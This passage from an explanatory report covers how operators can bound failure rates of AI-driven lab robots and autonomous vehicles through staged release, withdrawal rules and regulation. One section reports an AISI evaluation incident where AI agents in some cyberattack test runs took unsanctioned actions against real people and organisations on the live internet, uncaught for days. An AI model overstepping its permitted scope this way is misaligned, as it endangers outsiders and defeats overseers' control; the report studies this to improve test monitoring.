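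The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has moved away from raw counts of takeovers. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026), and annual reports listed their takeovers. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the new rules drop these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers after a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This removes much of the noise, but it could also leave out cases where the software worked normally but chose a dangerous manoeuvre, and a careful driver intervened in time.

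### Tests that cause harm

A trial on real equipment can itself produce critical deviations. An agent that exactly meets the laboratory's target would cause an average of three critical deviations during the 3 million transfers needed to show that it meets the target. Using water instead of acid makes the trial safer, but water pours differently and does not react as acid does, so some failures that would occur with acid will not occur in the trial.

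Live computer systems carry the same risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new language models can do in cyberattacks, normally against simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but attributes this partly to the vigilance of people outside the institute.

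Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, and if the runs were independent, the two-sided 95% interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. They were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the real uncertainty is larger. The figure also combines models that behaved very differently. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

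The 8.2% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

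The incident is more informative about how to run such tests. The actions began on 25 July 2026. General security monitoring caught them on 28 July, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. AISI now plans to require a reason for each grant of internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and check beforehand that agents can solve the task in the intended way. For a physical trial, the equivalent precautions are a barrier that does not depend on the agent's behaviour, a supervisor who can stop the run in time, and a task that the robot can complete safely.

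### Gradual release

No pilot of practical size can show that the laboratory's robots meet the target. An operator who wants to use the robots within six years therefore has to release them before the evidence is complete, but can limit the damage by starting with a small release.

The laboratory could limit the number of robots, the volume they may carry and how long they work unsupervised. Each robot makes 25,000 transfers a year. The table assumes that no critical deviation occurs and that the volume does not affect the rate.

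| Stage | Limits | Length | Total transfers | Upper bound at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 robots, 10 millilitres, a technician at each bench | 3 months | 12,500 | 240 per million |
| 2 | 5 robots, 100 millilitres, one technician for all | 6 months | 75,000 | 40 per million |
| 3 | 20 robots, up to one litre | 1 year | 575,000 | 5.2 per million |

The fleet would need almost five more clean years to reach 3 million transfers. Going slowly at first limits early deviations, when the rate is least certain, to 10 millilitres of acid instead of a litre, but the total evidence required stays the same. If the robots spill more often with larger vessels, though, the early record is little help in predicting later stages, and the count for large vessels has to start again. The analysis described above also has to cover interventions in the first stage before anyone calls the record clean.

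After n clean transfers, the upper bound on the rate of critical deviations is 3/n at 95% confidence, so the expected number in the next m similar transfers is at most 3m/n. When the laboratory moves from stage 1 to stage 2, n is 12,500 and m is 62,500, so the expected number of deviations in the new stage could be as high as 15. Keeping this bound to no more than one would require that each step add at most a third of the transfers completed so far. At that pace, growing from 12,500 transfers to 3 million would take about 19 steps.

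Most operators would find that too slow, so they also need rules for stopping. The laboratory should write these down before stage 1, because after a spill it is easy to find a plausible reason why it won't happen again. The simplest rule is to halt the whole fleet at the first critical deviation. This limits the damage to about one event, whatever the true rate is. But an agent that exactly meets the target has a 39% chance of at least one deviation in a year of full operation, so the rule will often halt an acceptable agent.

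It makes sense to pause and investigate after the first deviation, and to use a statistical rule for withdrawing the agent. Let p₀ be the target and p₂ a rate that the laboratory considers clearly unacceptable, say ten times higher. After k deviations in n transfers, the testers calculate

R = (p₂/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and withdraw the agent if R ever reaches 20. This reverses the sequential test for accepting an agent, and an agent that meets the target has at most a 5% chance of ever being withdrawn. With these numbers, the laboratory withdraws the agent if a second deviation occurs within the first 179,000 transfers, or a third within the first 435,000.

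The rule reacts slowly because only actual deviations trigger it. Near misses and justified interventions are more common, so the laboratory can also set limits for those, such as a pause if technicians have to prevent more than one spill in a week. These limits give an early warning, although nobody knows in advance how many near misses correspond to one accident.

The operator will check the upper bound every week, so it should use the sequential version of the calculation, which requires slightly more clean transfers. If the total was fixed in advance and one deviation occurs during 500,000 transfers, the upper bound is 9.5 per million. Under the progressive approach of He and colleagues, the laboratory would publish the bound the record supports at each stage and have someone with authority accept that risk, instead of claiming one per million from the start.

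### What survives an update

These figures apply to only one version of the agent. When developers retrain the policy or replace the language model, the count of clean transfers restarts at zero, even if the new version scores better on every benchmark.

As in replay, the old outcomes apply only to episodes where the new version acts the same way. If it acts differently in a share δ of episodes, its rate could exceed the old one by up to δ. The old record therefore supports the laboratory's target only if δ is below one in a million, which would mean the update changed almost nothing. In practice, testers have to examine the episodes that differ.

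Much of the work around the agent remains useful:

- The records of past work still show how often each kind of situation and hazard arises, as long as the new version does not change what people ask the robots to do.
- The hazard list, the staged scenes and the tests of interlocks remain valid, though the new version may need additional scenes.
- The simulator survives, but its measured error may not, because a new policy may grip vials in ways that the paired runs never covered.
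- The judge's error rates need checking again, since the new agent may fail in ways that look different on video.

Failures found in an old version are no longer a fair test of a new one once developers have trained the new version on them. Schwall and colleagues replayed Waymo's takeovers with the software that had been running at the time. They thought results from newer software could mislead, because its developers had already learned from those takeovers.

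If testers replace only the planner, part of the evidence about the controller still applies. But if the new planner words its commands differently, the controller's record may not cover them, and Watts and Cui's results show how much a change of wording can matter. Testers can compare the two planners' commands and concentrate on those that only the new planner gives. An operator that uses a language model over the internet should also have a contract that fixes the model's version, since otherwise the provider can replace it without warning.

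Frequent updates limit how much evidence routine use can provide about each version of the agent. If the laboratory changes the policy every three months, each version completes 125,000 transfers, and even a perfect record supports an upper bound of only 24 critical deviations per million transfers. The operator then has to choose between improving the agent often and gathering enough evidence about one version, or rely on parts that do not change, such as a mechanical limit on how much the robot can pour.

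### What rules and standards require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. The Act does not set values for these thresholds.

Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. They need an approved plan, informed consent from participants, and qualified supervisors. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is difficult when a robot pours acid. Tests may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. If these rules applied to the laboratory, its whole fleet could make 500,000 transfers in that time, enough for an upper bound of six critical deviations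 per million transfers.

These duties do not yet apply in full. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Two industry standards deal with driving more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance when a camera system works as designed but misreads a scene. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They set their own acceptance criteria and decide how much testing is enough to show that the system meets them. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is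 acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address but does not prescribe a failure rate either.

California's new rules take a similar approach. Manufacturers have to describe their safety case and explain how the evidence supports it. The DMV acknowledges that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it lets each manufacturer state which standards and methods it used. It also expects manufacturers to keep refining the safety case throughout the system's life, which handles updates better than a single approval would.

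California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be about one per 17,000 miles. In the RAND calculation, showing that a car matches the human death rate required 275 million miles, 5,500 times as many. The minimum mileage can reveal a bad system, but any further evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

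The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, but allows manufacturers to use another measure they can justify. Demonstrating that rate with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death.
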